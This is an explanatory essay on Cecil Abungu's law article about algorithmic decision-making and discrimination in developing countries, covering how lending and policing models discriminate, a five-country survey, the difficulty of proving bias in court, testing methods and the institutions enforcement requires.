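# Cecil Abungu on algorithmic decision-making and discrimination in developing countries

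## The article and how it says algorithms discriminate

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and Discrimination in Developing Countries* (2022) is a law journal article by Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan legal scholar, about what happens to discrimination law when computer systems take over decisions such as who gets a loan. Abungu argues that the methods lawyers have long used to prevent and prove discrimination work poorly against algorithms in every country. Researchers have proposed better methods, but these require open records, regular statistics, alert non-government groups and an active public enforcer, which Abungu thinks the vast majority of developing countries lack.

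The article grew out of a 2020 summer research fellowship at the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation that paid for the work. Abungu holds law degrees from Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and from Harvard. By 2021 he was a teaching fellow at Strathmore, where he presented the paper on 11 May at the first session of a new discussion series. The *Journal of Law, Technology and the Internet* then published it in its 2021–2022 volume.

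In its profile *Cecil Abungu*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) lists algorithmic discrimination among his recent research subjects, but this article is essentially his only work on it. His other writing on AI covers different subjects. In a prize-winning student paper, which he summarised in *How Democratic Culture Is Affecting the US-China Race to Develop AI*, he disputed the idea that democracy slows American AI development. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, argued that countries such as India and Singapore could matter a good deal in governing catastrophic risks from AI.

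### From past cases to a rule

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to reach a result. In older kinds of software, a programmer writes the rule, while in machine learning the computer derives it from past cases, called training data.

A lender might have records on thousands of past borrowers, with facts about each one and whether they repaid. A first algorithm searches those records for the function that best fits the patterns in them. This function is a fixed mapping from inputs (the facts about a borrower) to an output (a prediction of repayment), and the computer stores it as a model. A second algorithm then applies the model to people who have never borrowed before. Abungu takes this two-stage picture partly from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who call the first algorithm the "trainer" and the second the "screener". Some systems keep revising the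 function after release, so training and use overlap.

The result is a set of correlations. The model may capture that borrowers with a certain calling pattern repaid more often, but it doesn't include the reason, and the lender can act on the pattern without knowing it.

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as sex, ethnicity, religion or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. People who share one form a protected group. Direct discrimination (disparate treatment, in American usage) means treating someone worse because of such a trait, as when a lender marks applicants down for being women. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. For example, if a lender requires two years of payslips and far fewer women than men have formal jobs, the requirement may be unlawful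 even though it doesn't mention sex.

A proxy is a piece of data, such as a neighbourhood or a school, that reveals a protected characteristic without naming it. Abungu counts using proxies to reach a protected characteristic as a form of direct discrimination. He also allows for a looser kind of harm, where a system widens the gap between groups in a way many people would call unfair. On his account, bias is illegal only where a particular country's law prohibits it.

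The article covers both public bodies and private companies. Abungu cares about substantive outcomes, meaning whether protected groups end up worse off, and says in a footnote that he is not concerned with the fairness of the procedure. For example, he sets aside the view that a lender should never look at an applicant's religion, whatever the effect on lending. He can therefore accept a system that uses sensitive data if the results are better for the people whom the law protects.

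### Where the discrimination comes from

Abungu names three sources, which can also combine: modelling, training and usage.

Modelling comes first because data alone rarely determine which rule an algorithm should use. Several functions usually fit a large dataset about equally well, so the designers add assumptions, known as inductive bias, about what a good function looks like. Abungu's example is software that screens job applicants, for which someone has to define a "good" employee. If the employer decides that good employees are those with long unbroken service, women who took time off to have children will score badly, even if no one intended it.

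The example doesn't quite fit inductive bias. Deciding what counts as a good employee is a choice about what the system should predict, whereas inductive bias, strictly speaking, concerns which kinds of function the computer tends to learn once that choice is made. Abungu separates the two later in the article, when he discusses inspecting algorithms before use. The difference hardly matters here, since people make both choices and can bring their prejudices to either.

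A system trained on past cases picks up their prejudices and gaps. If a bank's officers spent twenty years turning away one ethnic group, the bank's records hold few members of that group who repaid, and a system that learns from those records is unlikely to rate the next applicant from the group well. Abungu adds that this kind of bias is hard to remove, because it often comes from a long history of structural injustice and removing it can make the predictions less accurate. Gaps in the data also cause harm. Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) questioned the accuracy of the facial recognition systems that Harare, Kampala and Johannesburg were introducing, because their training data did not represent the population. Letting a system keep learning while it is in use may not fix these problems, since the surroundings it learns from may be unrepresentative too.

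Usage is the source of discrimination most relevant to developing countries. A system that works acceptably in country A may discriminate in country B if nobody adjusts it. Abungu doesn't give specifics, but a credit model could discriminate in this way. A lender might take a model from a country where nearly every adult owns a phone and use it in a place where many wives share their husband's phone. The model would find almost no record of the wives' own habits and might score them as poor risks.

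Abungu draws on earlier work by Chinmayi Arun and Birhane. In *AI and the Global South* (2019), Arun described the dangers of bias, exclusion and bad design for people in poorer countries, and noted that they can be worse where people have no access to human rights law or institutional remedies. This is close to Abungu's own thesis. He also uses Arun's observation that the technology and capital behind AI rest "in Northern hands", and follows Birhane in expecting companies that sell these tools to target the developing world aggressively.

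Birhane's case is broader and angrier than Abungu's. Birhane is as concerned with dependence and profit as with discrimination, and treats the import of Western software as a new form of colonialism that also stunts local products. Birhane does not reject AI in general, or even all AI from the West. The essay's main evidence that a tool that works in one place can fail in another is that mammograms, which have worked in rich countries, do not effectively reduce deaths from breast cancer in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Mammography is not an algorithm, but the example shows how a method can depend on conditions that its designers had no reason to write down.

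### Where Abungu found algorithms in use

Abungu looked at five countries to find out how far such systems had spread. An annexure to the article gives the results as of around 2021.

| Country | Lending | Policing | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Tala, Branch, Saida, FarmDrive | None listed | Government plan to allocate new housing units by algorithm |
| India | Tala, Branch, SalaryDost | Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System; facial recognition | Prediction of school dropouts in Andhra Pradesh |
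| Nigeria | Branch, Paylater, Palmcredit, QuickCheck, Aella Credit, KiaKia, FairMoney | None listed | None listed |
| South Africa | None listed | Cmore | None listed |
| Philippines | Tala, Lenddo | None listed | Suggestions that software could predict court rulings |

Most of the list is about lending by phone. Tala makes very small loans, and its app collects data on whom applicants contact most, how they use social media, where they go and whether they pay their bills on time. Branch gives more weight to financial data, such as the applicant's mobile money balance and other loans, and considers social media less useful. Tala claims not to use gender, race, ethnicity, religion, disability or several other traits in its decisions. Abungu worries about people who leave little digital trace. City dwellers produce a lot of the data that the app collects, but someone with poor coverage or an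 old phone may look like a bad risk simply because the app has little data on them.

That is plausible, but living in the countryside is not usually a legally protected characteristic. The disadvantage is discrimination in the legal sense only if thin phone records correlate with a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, and Abungu does not show that they do in Tala's case.

Police use some of the systems, and a mistake by them might deprive someone of their liberty. Police in Delhi, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan have used the Indian crime-mapping tool to predict offences. South African police have used Cmore, which combines reports from patrol units with material from drones and other sensors, against theft, illicit drugs and public protest. In Andhra Pradesh, more than 10,000 schools have used a Microsoft system that looks for patterns in pupils' results, school buildings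 and teachers' skills. It is meant to help the government direct its programmes to places where children are likely to drop out, so a mistake would leave a child without help.

The survey shows that these systems exist, but not that any of them discriminates, because Abungu measures no outcomes, such as approval rates for women and men or arrests by ethnic group. Some entries are also thinly sourced. The description of how Tala uses its data comes from the company's own blog, and the entries on the Nigerian lenders and the Andhra Pradesh scheme have no citations. Hiring is a standard case in writing about biased algorithms, but it appears only in the illustration of the "good" employee, and the survey lists no hiring system in any of the five countries.

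Abungu also takes the case for these tools seriously. Tala presents its scoring as a way for people with no credit history to get loans, and FarmDrive does much the same for smallholder farmers whom banks would otherwise ignore. Governments with poor populations and inefficient services have good reason to want such tools. Abungu calls the argument that the benefits outweigh the harms powerful, but objects that it is only about people as a group. Average welfare can rise even when the gains go to those who were already comfortable and marginalised groups fall further behind.

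### Whether an algorithm is worse than a biased person

Abungu considers discrimination by machine-learning systems "far more worrisome" than discrimination by people. He quotes the researchers Natalia Criado and Jose Such, who hold that algorithms can discriminate more consistently, more systematically and on a larger scale than older practices. He argues that organisations adopt automated decision-making widely because it is quick and cheap, and that the systems then rapidly repeat any discriminatory effect from case to case. For example, a flawed scoring rule in a lending app affects everyone who uses the app, while a prejudiced loan officer harms only the people who come to one desk.

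Isaac Rutenberg, who directed Strathmore's centre for intellectual property and information technology law, gave the formal response to the paper in May 2021 and disagreed. Strathmore Law School (2021) published a short account of the session by Tasneem Pirbhai, the student who moderated it. Rutenberg granted that algorithms may discriminate on a greater scale, but said this does not necessarily make the discrimination worse, only easier to identify. He added that pointing out discrimination is not the same as preventing it.

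Rutenberg has a point. A thousand loan officers who each turn away slightly too many women may harm as many people as a single biased rule, but their prejudice is spread across a thousand separate judgments with different excuses, while the rule produces one regular pattern. A refused applicant knows only about their own refusal, however, and the lender holds the rest of the records. The advantage Rutenberg describes therefore helps little until an outsider can compare results across groups, which is why Abungu's institutional conditions are relevant.

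The consistency of algorithms probably supports Abungu's argument more than their scale does. A person treated unfairly by one clerk can try another, but a uniform rule reduces that chance. The size of the effect depends on how many lenders use the same rule or data. In Kenya, Tala and Branch weigh different things, so a person with few online contacts and a healthy mobile wallet might fail with one and succeed with the other. Abungu gives no figures for how many people each lender serves, so it is hard to say how much of the danger he describes already existed.

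Abungu kept the claim about scale in the published version without answering Rutenberg by name. Rutenberg had also asked for more on who writes the algorithms and what bias their backgrounds introduce. The article offers little on this beyond Arun's point that the designers are mostly from the North.

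## Whether existing law can prove discrimination by an algorithm

Abungu says that the law in almost every country requires a claimant to show at least a significant correlation to prove discrimination. The correlation must be between a protected characteristic and the decision in a direct discrimination case, or between a particular rule and its disproportionate effect on a protected group in an indirect one. Claimants have often shown this against human decision-makers, but Abungu thinks it is nearly impossible to show against algorithms unless the law changes.

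His reason is that nobody can easily tell which input produced the result. A model may use hundreds of facts about an applicant, and the weight of each can depend on the others. Some systems also change their decision rules regularly, so the rule used to refuse a loan in March may no longer exist when a court hears the case in November.

This works better for direct discrimination than for indirect discrimination. A woman who says that a lender marked her down for being a woman needs to show that her sex, or a proxy for it, affected her score. If she claims indirect discrimination, she may be able to treat the whole model as the rule and show only that far fewer women than men get loans. Abungu doesn't separate the two, and the indirect claim depends largely on whether a court will accept a whole model as one rule.

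### Deleting the protected characteristic

Abungu expects a law forbidding lenders to use sex, religion and similar traits as inputs to achieve little, because the remaining data usually still contain the information. Kazungu Mrashui's *Algorithmic Bias in Hiring Algorithms* (2024) gives an example from Kenya, where a system with no entry for sex can infer it from the name of a girls' school. The lender could remove schools too, but Abungu thinks that a model would recover the trait from the other data, and that no version of this approach is promising.

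Abungu relies here on Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia who studies credit pricing. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) gives that name to the hope that lawyers can make algorithms non-discriminatory by controlling their inputs. Gillis distinguishes inputs that accurately record an unfair world from inputs that measure people badly. For example, a woman's recorded income may be low because employers underpay women, or because the records miss part of what she earns.

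Removing sex or race from a model's data can make bad measurement more harmful. If women receive more of their pay in cash, a woman with a recorded income of 20,000 shillings may repay as reliably as a man with 30,000. A model with data on sex can learn this and adjust. Without that data, the model has to treat the same recorded income the same way for everyone, so it underrates the women. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) make the same point about college admissions in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. If teachers write weaker references for pupils of one race, only a model with data on race can detect that those pupils later do better than their references suggest. They add that the law often aims to prevent this use of race, and that whether it is legal is unclear.

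Deletion also makes a system harder to check, because a lender that keeps no record of sex can't compare its results for women and men.

Abungu thinks two variations would work little better. The first is for regulators to list the permitted inputs, but a short list makes predictions less accurate and may discourage lenders from using tools that would have helped marginalised borrowers. Gillis also warns that excluding many inputs can entrench the status quo, and proposes that regulators test outcomes instead. The second is for designers to alter the training data to offset past bias. Abungu objects that the fault may lie outside the data, and that nobody knows how a model will perform until it runs in a real environment. That last objection applies to any precaution taken before use, and while it is a reason to test the altered system afterwards, it is only a weak reason not to alter the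 data.

An audit from Latin America gives some evidence on deletion. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe an audit by Eticas in 2019 and 2020 of a national child-welfare model. The model scored 3.9 million children, using 280 variables from seven administrative sources, and produced monthly lists of children for local offices to prioritise. Its developers had deliberately left out indigenous status, but the auditors found that indigenous children still received higher predicted risk than other children, at 1.0 against 0.78 on their relative measure. Scores also rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, which may explain the difference, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't trace it to particular variables.

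These figures compare the model's predictions, not its errors. The model estimated a child's chance of entering a programme that separates children from their families, and indigenous children may have entered it more often, whether because of greater need or because of how officials had treated their families in the past. The auditors also didn't report a version of the model that included indigenous status, so the audit can't show that deleting it widened the gap. The audit covers only one system, in an unnamed country, and the auditors' account is the only public one because the commissioning institutions never published the report. Still, the difference remained after the deletion, and no one could monitor it any longer using the model's own variables, which supports the more modest part of Abungu's argument.

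### A lender that doesn't record sex

Suppose a claimant challenges a lender that removed sex from its data. The lender's model approved 60 per cent of 1,000 male applicants and 42 per cent of 1,000 female applicants, a ratio of 0.70. Abungu mentions an 80 per cent rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, which is about eight times its standard error.

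A woman whom the lender refuses receives only a message on her phone. To suspect discrimination, she would have to learn that a model made the decision and then get the approval figures for men and women. The lender may not have these figures and might need to work them out from copies of identity cards.

If she gets the figures, she could try to prove direct discrimination. Her application has no entry for sex, so she can't test the model by changing "woman" to "man" and running it again. An expert would have to find the inputs that together stand in for sex, which requires access to the model and preferably to its training data. The ratio of 0.70 may be enough to prove indirect discrimination if the court treats the model as the rule.

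The lender would then justify using the model, probably by saying that the model predicts repayment well and allows it to lend to more people at lower cost. It could show that, among the 1,020 customers it approved, those with higher scores repaid more often. But it has no repayment records for the 400 men and 580 women it refused. Gillis notes this weakness in credit data, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The woman can argue that many of the 580 women would have repaid, but she has no records to prove it.

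According to Abungu, in several legal systems she would finally have to propose an alternative that serves the lender's purpose with less harm to women. Suppose that dropping one input, the length of an applicant's phone record, would raise approvals among women to 500, leave approvals among men at 600 and cost the lender nothing, so that the ratio rose to 0.83. Someone with the model and the data could find this by testing different versions. The woman has neither, and she has no computer scientist to do the work. Abungu describes her position as "a remarkably distorted power imbalance".

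### Why algorithms may be easier to examine than people

Kleinberg and colleagues start from the premise that discrimination by people is already hard to prove. A manager accused of bias may lie, or may not know why one candidate seemed better than another. Nobody can rerun the manager's judgment with one fact about the candidate changed.

An investigator can inspect an algorithm's training data, see which outcome the designers chose to predict, and feed in altered applications. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the investigator has to run the model to find out what it will do, because reading the code won't reveal this. With these checks, the investigator can tell whether a gap comes from the choice of outcome, the inputs, the screening rule, or disadvantages that existed before anyone applied. In the lender's case, the investigator could distinguish a badly chosen input from a real difference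 in women's incomes.

All of this depends on the lender keeping its model and training data and letting outsiders examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues say this would take new legal requirements, and warn that without safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

Abungu grants that Kleinberg and colleagues are partly right but gives two reasons to remain concerned. The first is that courts developed their methods for human decisions, and those methods fall short for algorithms unless modified. The second is scale, which does little to show that the discrimination is difficult to prove. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about methods, since they also want new rules. The main difference is that they write about the American legal system, where compulsory record-keeping is a plausible next reform, while Abungu has in mind countries that he thinks lack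 the institutions to make such a rule work.

### Why Selmi thinks existing standards are enough

The American law professor Michael Selmi went further in *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law* (2021), arguing that existing American standards should prove adequate. He thinks that algorithms will probably discriminate less than people do, and that most of those in use are complicated but readable, much like the statistical models that American courts have assessed since the 1970s. He wrote that black-box systems, whose decisions people struggle to decipher, made up a relatively small portion, though this is the part of his argument most likely to have dated.

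Selmi also denies that proxies are a new problem. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a case about state employees who advised farmers in North Carolina, Black agents earned less than white ones, partly because agents responsible for tobacco earned more and virtually all of them were white. A statistician who treated the choice of crop as neutral would have explained the discrimination away. Selmi says lawyers have long known how to challenge such variables, and he thinks removing tainted data is probably the easiest way to reduce bias. Gillis and Abungu disagree, and the child-welfare audit counts somewhat against him, because a lawyer can challenge one suspicious variable much more easily than a pattern spread across 280 variables.

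His argument about black boxes is more persuasive. American law on indirect discrimination in employment and housing has three stages:

- The claimant shows that an identified practice caused a statistically significant disparity.
- The defendant then has to prove that the practice is necessary.
- If the defendant succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

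The employment statute allows a claimant to treat a decision-making process as a single practice if its parts are "not capable of separation for analysis". Selmi argues that this describes a black-box algorithm, and notes that courts have already treated mortgage lending as one practice. So the woman in the example would not need to know which input harmed her, at least if her claim fell under one of these statutes. This answers much of Abungu's point about the missing link, but only for indirect discrimination in the United States.

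At the next stage, Selmi thinks opacity hurts the defendant. A lender that can't explain its model can only ask the court to trust that it works, and Selmi knows of no case in which a court accepted such a defence. He compares this defence to one in a case about Philadelphia's transit police, who required applicants to run a mile and a half in twelve minutes. Fewer women passed, and the employer argued that faster officers were always better. The court insisted that the standard reflect the minimum the job required. Similarly, a lender would have to show that the people it refused were worse risks in some meaningful way. Selmi adds that if courts accepted unexplained models, no claimant could propose an alternative, and the third stage would become pointless.

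Selmi concedes several points that weaken the conclusion. When he wrote, no court had decided a case about an inscrutable algorithm, and courts sometimes defer to professionally designed tests. A defendant probably satisfies the second stage if its model correlates with a valid measure of performance and the defendant can identify what separates the people it accepts from those it rejects. A lender with a readable model could therefore win this stage, and the woman would again have to look for an alternative. Selmi suggests that a claimant could build a rival algorithm for this purpose, but thinks the cost would exceed what the law intended.

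Trade secrets worry Selmi less, because a judge can order a company to disclose them confidentially to a small number of people. But that only helps someone who has already brought a case. Selmi himself remarks, when discussing how freely companies could adjust their systems, that most employees would never know how their employer made its decisions. His argument is mainly about what happens once a claimant is in court with statistics and an expert, while Abungu mainly worries that in most developing countries she won't get that far.

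### What a claimant would have to prove in Kenya

Mrashui's article can be used to test the argument in Kenya, one of the countries Abungu discusses. According to Mrashui, Kenyan law is broad enough to cover algorithms. Article 27 of the constitution forbids both direct and indirect discrimination, by private parties as well as the state. Section 5 of the Employment Act extends this to recruitment and puts the burden on the employer to prove that there was no discrimination.

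In *GMV v Bank of Africa Kenya* (2013), as Mrashui describes it, the employment court said that an employer has to justify its decision only after the claimant shows four things: that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, that she suffered from the decision, and that there is a nexus, or link, between the decision and her protected characteristic. A rejected applicant can usually prove the first three from her own papers, but Abungu says algorithms hide the fourth. Section 5 is therefore a less serious problem for Abungu's general claim than it first appears. An employer that can't explain its software would have trouble proving its innocence, but it doesn't have to until the claimant has shown the nexus.

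The woman refused a loan is worse off, since the Employment Act binds employers, not lenders. She would have to rely on the constitution, which Mrashui reports is harder. In *Samson Gwer v Kenya Medical Research Institute* (2020), the Supreme Court required a higher standard of proof for constitutional rights claims than the balance of probabilities used in other civil cases.

*Methodist Church in Kenya v Fugicha* is more helpful to her. By Mrashui's account, the court there adopted a test for indirect discrimination from a British school case. Mrashui also cites a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *Gichuru v Package Insurance Brokers*, for the test. The court identifies the rule, compares the groups it affects, asks whether it also disadvantaged the claimant personally, and considers whether it is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. The test does not obviously require her to show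 how the model works internally. The rule could be the model itself, and the comparison could be between 60 and 42 per cent.

The lender might still dispute that the rule harmed her personally. If it had approved women at the same rate as men, 180 more women would have received loans, fewer than a third of the 580 it refused. She can't show that she would have been among the 180 without seeing how the model ranked her.

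It is also uncertain whether she would have to propose an alternative. Mrashui, like Abungu, says that the burden returns to the claimant at this point, but cites only an American law review article as authority. In the *Fugicha* test, alternatives would seem to belong under proportionality. If the lender has to prove that its model is proportionate, it would presumably also have to explain why a less harmful version wouldn't do. One of the heavier burdens in Abungu's account would then fall on the lender, which holds the data.

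Mrashui nevertheless agrees with Abungu about the practical result. Applicants rarely learn that an employer used an algorithm, rejections rarely include reasons, and an employer could call on the software's developers for statistics in its defence. As of 2024, the Kenyan courts had not heard a case about algorithmic bias in hiring, so nobody knows how much evidence of a nexus they would demand. The closest case Mrashui found concerned an Absa Bank employee who was dismissed after the bank's performance management system unfairly rated her as a poor performer for two years. The employment court ordered the bank to compensate her. But she had sued for unfair dismissal, which depends on how the bank treated her and doesn't require figures on how its system rated anyone else.

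## Testing algorithms, and the institutions this requires

If a borrower who was refused a loan can't prove that the model's decision was discriminatory, someone with better access to the model has to examine it. Abungu divides the proposals for doing this into ex ante and ex post scrutiny. Ex ante scrutiny means examining an algorithm's code, training data and design choices before anyone runs it. Ex post scrutiny means running the algorithm, in a test or in real use, and comparing the results across groups.

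### Inspecting an algorithm before it runs

Inspection works best in what computer scientists call white-box cases, where a person can read and understand the code or where the training data are widely available. Abungu describes two methods. In model checking, an engineer writes the ban on discrimination as a property that the program must always have, for example that two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision. In the mathematical approach, the engineer writes the ban as a formula over a dataset, for example that women's approval rate must be at least four-fifths of men's.

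An inspector can also look at the designers' decisions, if the designers have kept the records that Kleinberg and colleagues call for. Abungu would include the inductive bias in that review.

Testing an algorithm requires a precise definition of discrimination, and lawyers disagree about how much bias is unlawful. A program can pass a test based on one definition and fail one based on another. Some countries also leave their list of protected characteristics open, so nobody can write a complete set of tests.

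An experiment by Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, shows how inspecting a model's variables can mislead. They trained the same kind of model ten times to predict loan defaults, each time on a different random sample from one simulated population. More than eighty variables were available, and the ones the model used varied considerably from sample to sample. Yet the predicted risks for each racial group looked much the same in the models they compared. An inspector who judged the models by their variables might have condemned one and cleared another, although both made similar predictions for each group.

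### Running it and comparing the results

Abungu prefers ex post scrutiny mainly because anyone who can run a model can see what it does, while a company may keep its code secret and even published code may be impossible to interpret. A bad result also gives the operator a reason to replace the model. American lawyers argue over whether adjusting a model to help one race is itself direct discrimination. Abungu says most other countries settled this question long ago, but he cites no source.

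One of his examples is FairTest, a software tool that Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2017) built for developers. It searches for strong associations, unexplained by any legitimate factor, between a program's outputs and a protected characteristic. Because an average across all users can hide or even reverse what happens within smaller groups, the tool also repeatedly splits users into subgroups, choosing the splits that make the association strongest. When Tramèr and colleagues tried it on a model that predicted hospital visits, they found that the model was accurate overall but its errors fell mainly on elderly people, especially those with certain existing conditions.

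FairTest needs data on the protected characteristic. Tramèr and colleagues meant it for honest developers, not for companies that hide what they do. They also explain why an outsider who tests a system with invented customer profiles can miss discrimination. Staples offered discounts to online customers who lived near a rival's shop, and poorer customers generally lived further away. Invented profiles would reveal the effect on poorer people only if the tester had built that link between income and location into them.

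Gillis and Spiess propose that a regulator do the testing. In their "discrimination stress test", the regulator applies a lender's pricing rule to a hypothetical population before the lender uses it. The test is modelled on those that show whether a bank could survive a recession. Gillis and Spiess call it ex ante regulation because it happens before the rule is used, but Abungu classes it as ex post scrutiny because it examines the rule's results.

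The result of a test depends heavily on the population used. When Gillis and Spiess applied one rule to simulated borrowers in the Boston area, the predicted risks for white and minority borrowers were very similar in the more rural parts and quite different in the urban county. A regulator would therefore learn little about Kenyan borrowers from a test on American ones. Gillis and Spiess would use the same population for every lender and keep it secret, so that lenders can't tune their models to pass. The lender doesn't need to record race or sex as long as the regulator's test data include them, so the regulator could still test the lender in the earlier example, which had deleted sex from its data.

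Gillis later set the test out in three steps:

- The lender chooses its inputs and its algorithm, and produces a pricing rule.
- The regulator applies the rule to a dataset of people.
- The regulator decides whether the differences between groups amount to discrimination.

Most of the difficulty is in the last step. A regulator can ask whether the rule treats "similarly situated" people alike, but someone has to decide which similarities count. If everything that predicts default counts, the rule passes by definition. Gillis regards this as a moral and political choice that no one can settle with statistics. A regulator can also ask whether the rule widens or narrows the gap compared with some baseline.

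Abungu accepts that testing has limits. A test population may differ from the real one in some critical way, and a model that keeps learning may have changed by the time a review ends. He gives the example of Google's algorithm, which changed more than 3,200 times in 2018. Google's staff made most of those changes to its search engine, so the example shows how quickly a company can revise a system rather than how much a model changes as it learns.

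He nevertheless writes that there "seems to be consensus" that ex post scrutiny offers the best chance of preventing and proving discrimination. His only source is *The responsible AI framework*, a web page by the consultancy PwC. A 2025 copy of the page says that the most effective controls are those built in during design and implementation, which if anything contradicts his claim, although PwC may have changed the wording since Abungu cited it. Gillis and Spiess provide better support for his preference, with a good argument and simulations, but their work alone doesn't show a consensus, and Kleinberg and colleagues want design records as well as tests.

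### What testing the lender would show

The invented lender approved 600 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. Suppose that 700 applicants of each sex would in fact repay.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 560 | 406 |
| Would repay, refused | 140 | 294 |
| Would default, approved | 40 | 14 |
| Would default, refused | 260 | 286 |

The lender has turned away 140 creditworthy men and 294 creditworthy women. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the American law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) judges such errors by comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. A false positive here is a creditworthy applicant whom the model marks as a bad risk, and a false negative is a future defaulter whom it approves. For men the rates are 20 per cent (140 of 700) and 13.3 per cent (40 of 300), a ratio of 1.5. For women they are 42 per cent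 and 4.7 per cent, a ratio of 9, which means the model's errors are weighted much more towards wrongful refusal for women than for men.

Hellman focuses on this ratio because the right decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil suit, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go. A system with very different ratios for two groups appears to weigh mistakes about them differently. Hellman treats this as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as proof.

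Abungu says that the method needs constant reference to baseline data, meaning figures on how protected groups fared before. But calculating the ratio requires knowing who would have repaid, and lenders rarely learn this about people they refuse. A lender could find out by approving a random sample of the applicants its model rejects, though some of those loans would go bad. Its existing records provide only weak evidence. One in 15 of the approved men defaults, against one in 30 of the approved women, which suggests that women faced a stricter standard, but average default rates can differ even if everyone faces the same cut-off.

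Baseline data are needed to tell whether the model made things better or worse. If loan officers had previously approved 60 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women, the ratio of approval rates was 0.60. With the new ratio of 0.70, approval rates are still unequal, but the gap has narrowed. Both ratios fall below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule of thumb. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that this is a crude test and not a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

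A useful baseline includes the approval rates as well as their ratio. If the loan officers had approved 80 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women, the old ratio would also have been 0.60, but the new model would have cut the number of women with loans from 480 to 420.

A lender can supply the baseline for testing its algorithm, so the baseline doesn't have to come from a national statistics office. Gillis describes how the American online lender Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional credit data and no machine learning. A regulator in Nairobi could ask a lender for the same comparison. This makes official statistics less essential than Abungu suggests, at least for lending, though the regulator would still need to know which applicants were women and have the power to require the comparison. Gillis adds that existing practice is a low standard, and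 that regulators should raise it over time.

### The three conditions

Abungu concludes that effective scrutiny depends on three institutional conditions: a public body that actively polices discrimination, watchful non-government groups, and transparency with regular statistics on disparities. He derives these from American and British cases.

Abungu wants a public body because few refused applicants could bring a case themselves. Courts cannot act until someone brings a case, and legislatures lack the staff and time for repeated investigations. He gives three American examples. The federal housing department took action against Facebook in 2019 for letting advertisers hide housing listings from people with certain protected characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises consumer lending, assessed Upstart's model. New York's financial regulator investigated whether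 Apple's credit card gave women lower limits.

These regulators were less proactive than the examples imply. Abungu notes that New York acted only after a customer complained on Twitter that his credit limit was far higher than his wife's. ProPublica had reported on Facebook's advertising tools in 2016, three years before the housing department acted. Gillis and Spiess point out that in its 2017 letter, the bureau promised not to take action against Upstart under the credit discrimination statute. Upstart did have to report back, and by 2020 the terms included its model's accuracy for each group. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026) argue in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* that American enforcement still takes too little account of predictions that are less valid for some groups than for others.

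ProPublica is also the main example of a non-government watchdog. In 2016 it studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It compared the predictions for about 10,000 defendants with what they did over the next two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been marked high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both races. Hellman explains that both could be right, because a tool that makes mistakes generally can't satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

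ProPublica could do the study because Florida has strong public records laws and Broward County released the data. Transparency also mattered in Britain, where the non-profit Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged an algorithm that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. By Abungu's account, the tool became known only because officials showed it to some lawyers visiting a visa centre. The challengers then relied on existing statistics and on what the Home Office disclosed in letters before the case. The Home Office dropped the tool before a court could rule.

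Abungu mentions no regulator in his account of either COMPAS or the visa tool, so his own cases suggest that the three conditions help but are not all necessary. Both cases also involved the state, which must answer public records requests. But most of the systems he found in developing countries belong to private lenders, and an ordinary public records law would not give the public access to their files.

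### What the five-country survey found

Abungu checked for these conditions in Kenya, India, Nigeria, South Africa and the Philippines. His annexure gives the details, as of about 2021.

| Country | Public enforcement | Groups watching algorithms | Access to public records | Statistics on protected groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Commissions exist, but no evidence that they investigate unprompted | No evidence | Offices ignore many requests or refuse them late | One-off studies |
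| India | Commission without enforcement powers | None outside government | No proof of a culture of transparency | No entry |
| Nigeria | Commission lacks independence and power | No evidence | Few replies, and court orders are hard to enforce | Mostly one-off studies |
| South Africa | Commission too weak, but Equality Courts hear cases | No evidence | Anything from full disclosure to silence | Sex and race only |
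| Philippines | No evidence that the commission usually acts | No evidence | Varies by agency | Yearly figures on women and men, frequent studies of ethnic groups |

He concludes from this that all five countries struggle with all three conditions. He found that each has laws against discrimination and an independent human rights office, but that none of these offices actively polices discrimination and that executive agencies play no role.

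The annexure is less tidy than the conclusion. India is missing from the table on statistics, and the main summary of the survey doesn't discuss statistics. The Indian entry on enforcement says "there is evidence" that the human rights commission proactively investigates discrimination, but the word "no" is almost certainly missing, since the summary says the opposite. The Indian entry on non-government groups is mostly about NITI Aayog, a government think tank.

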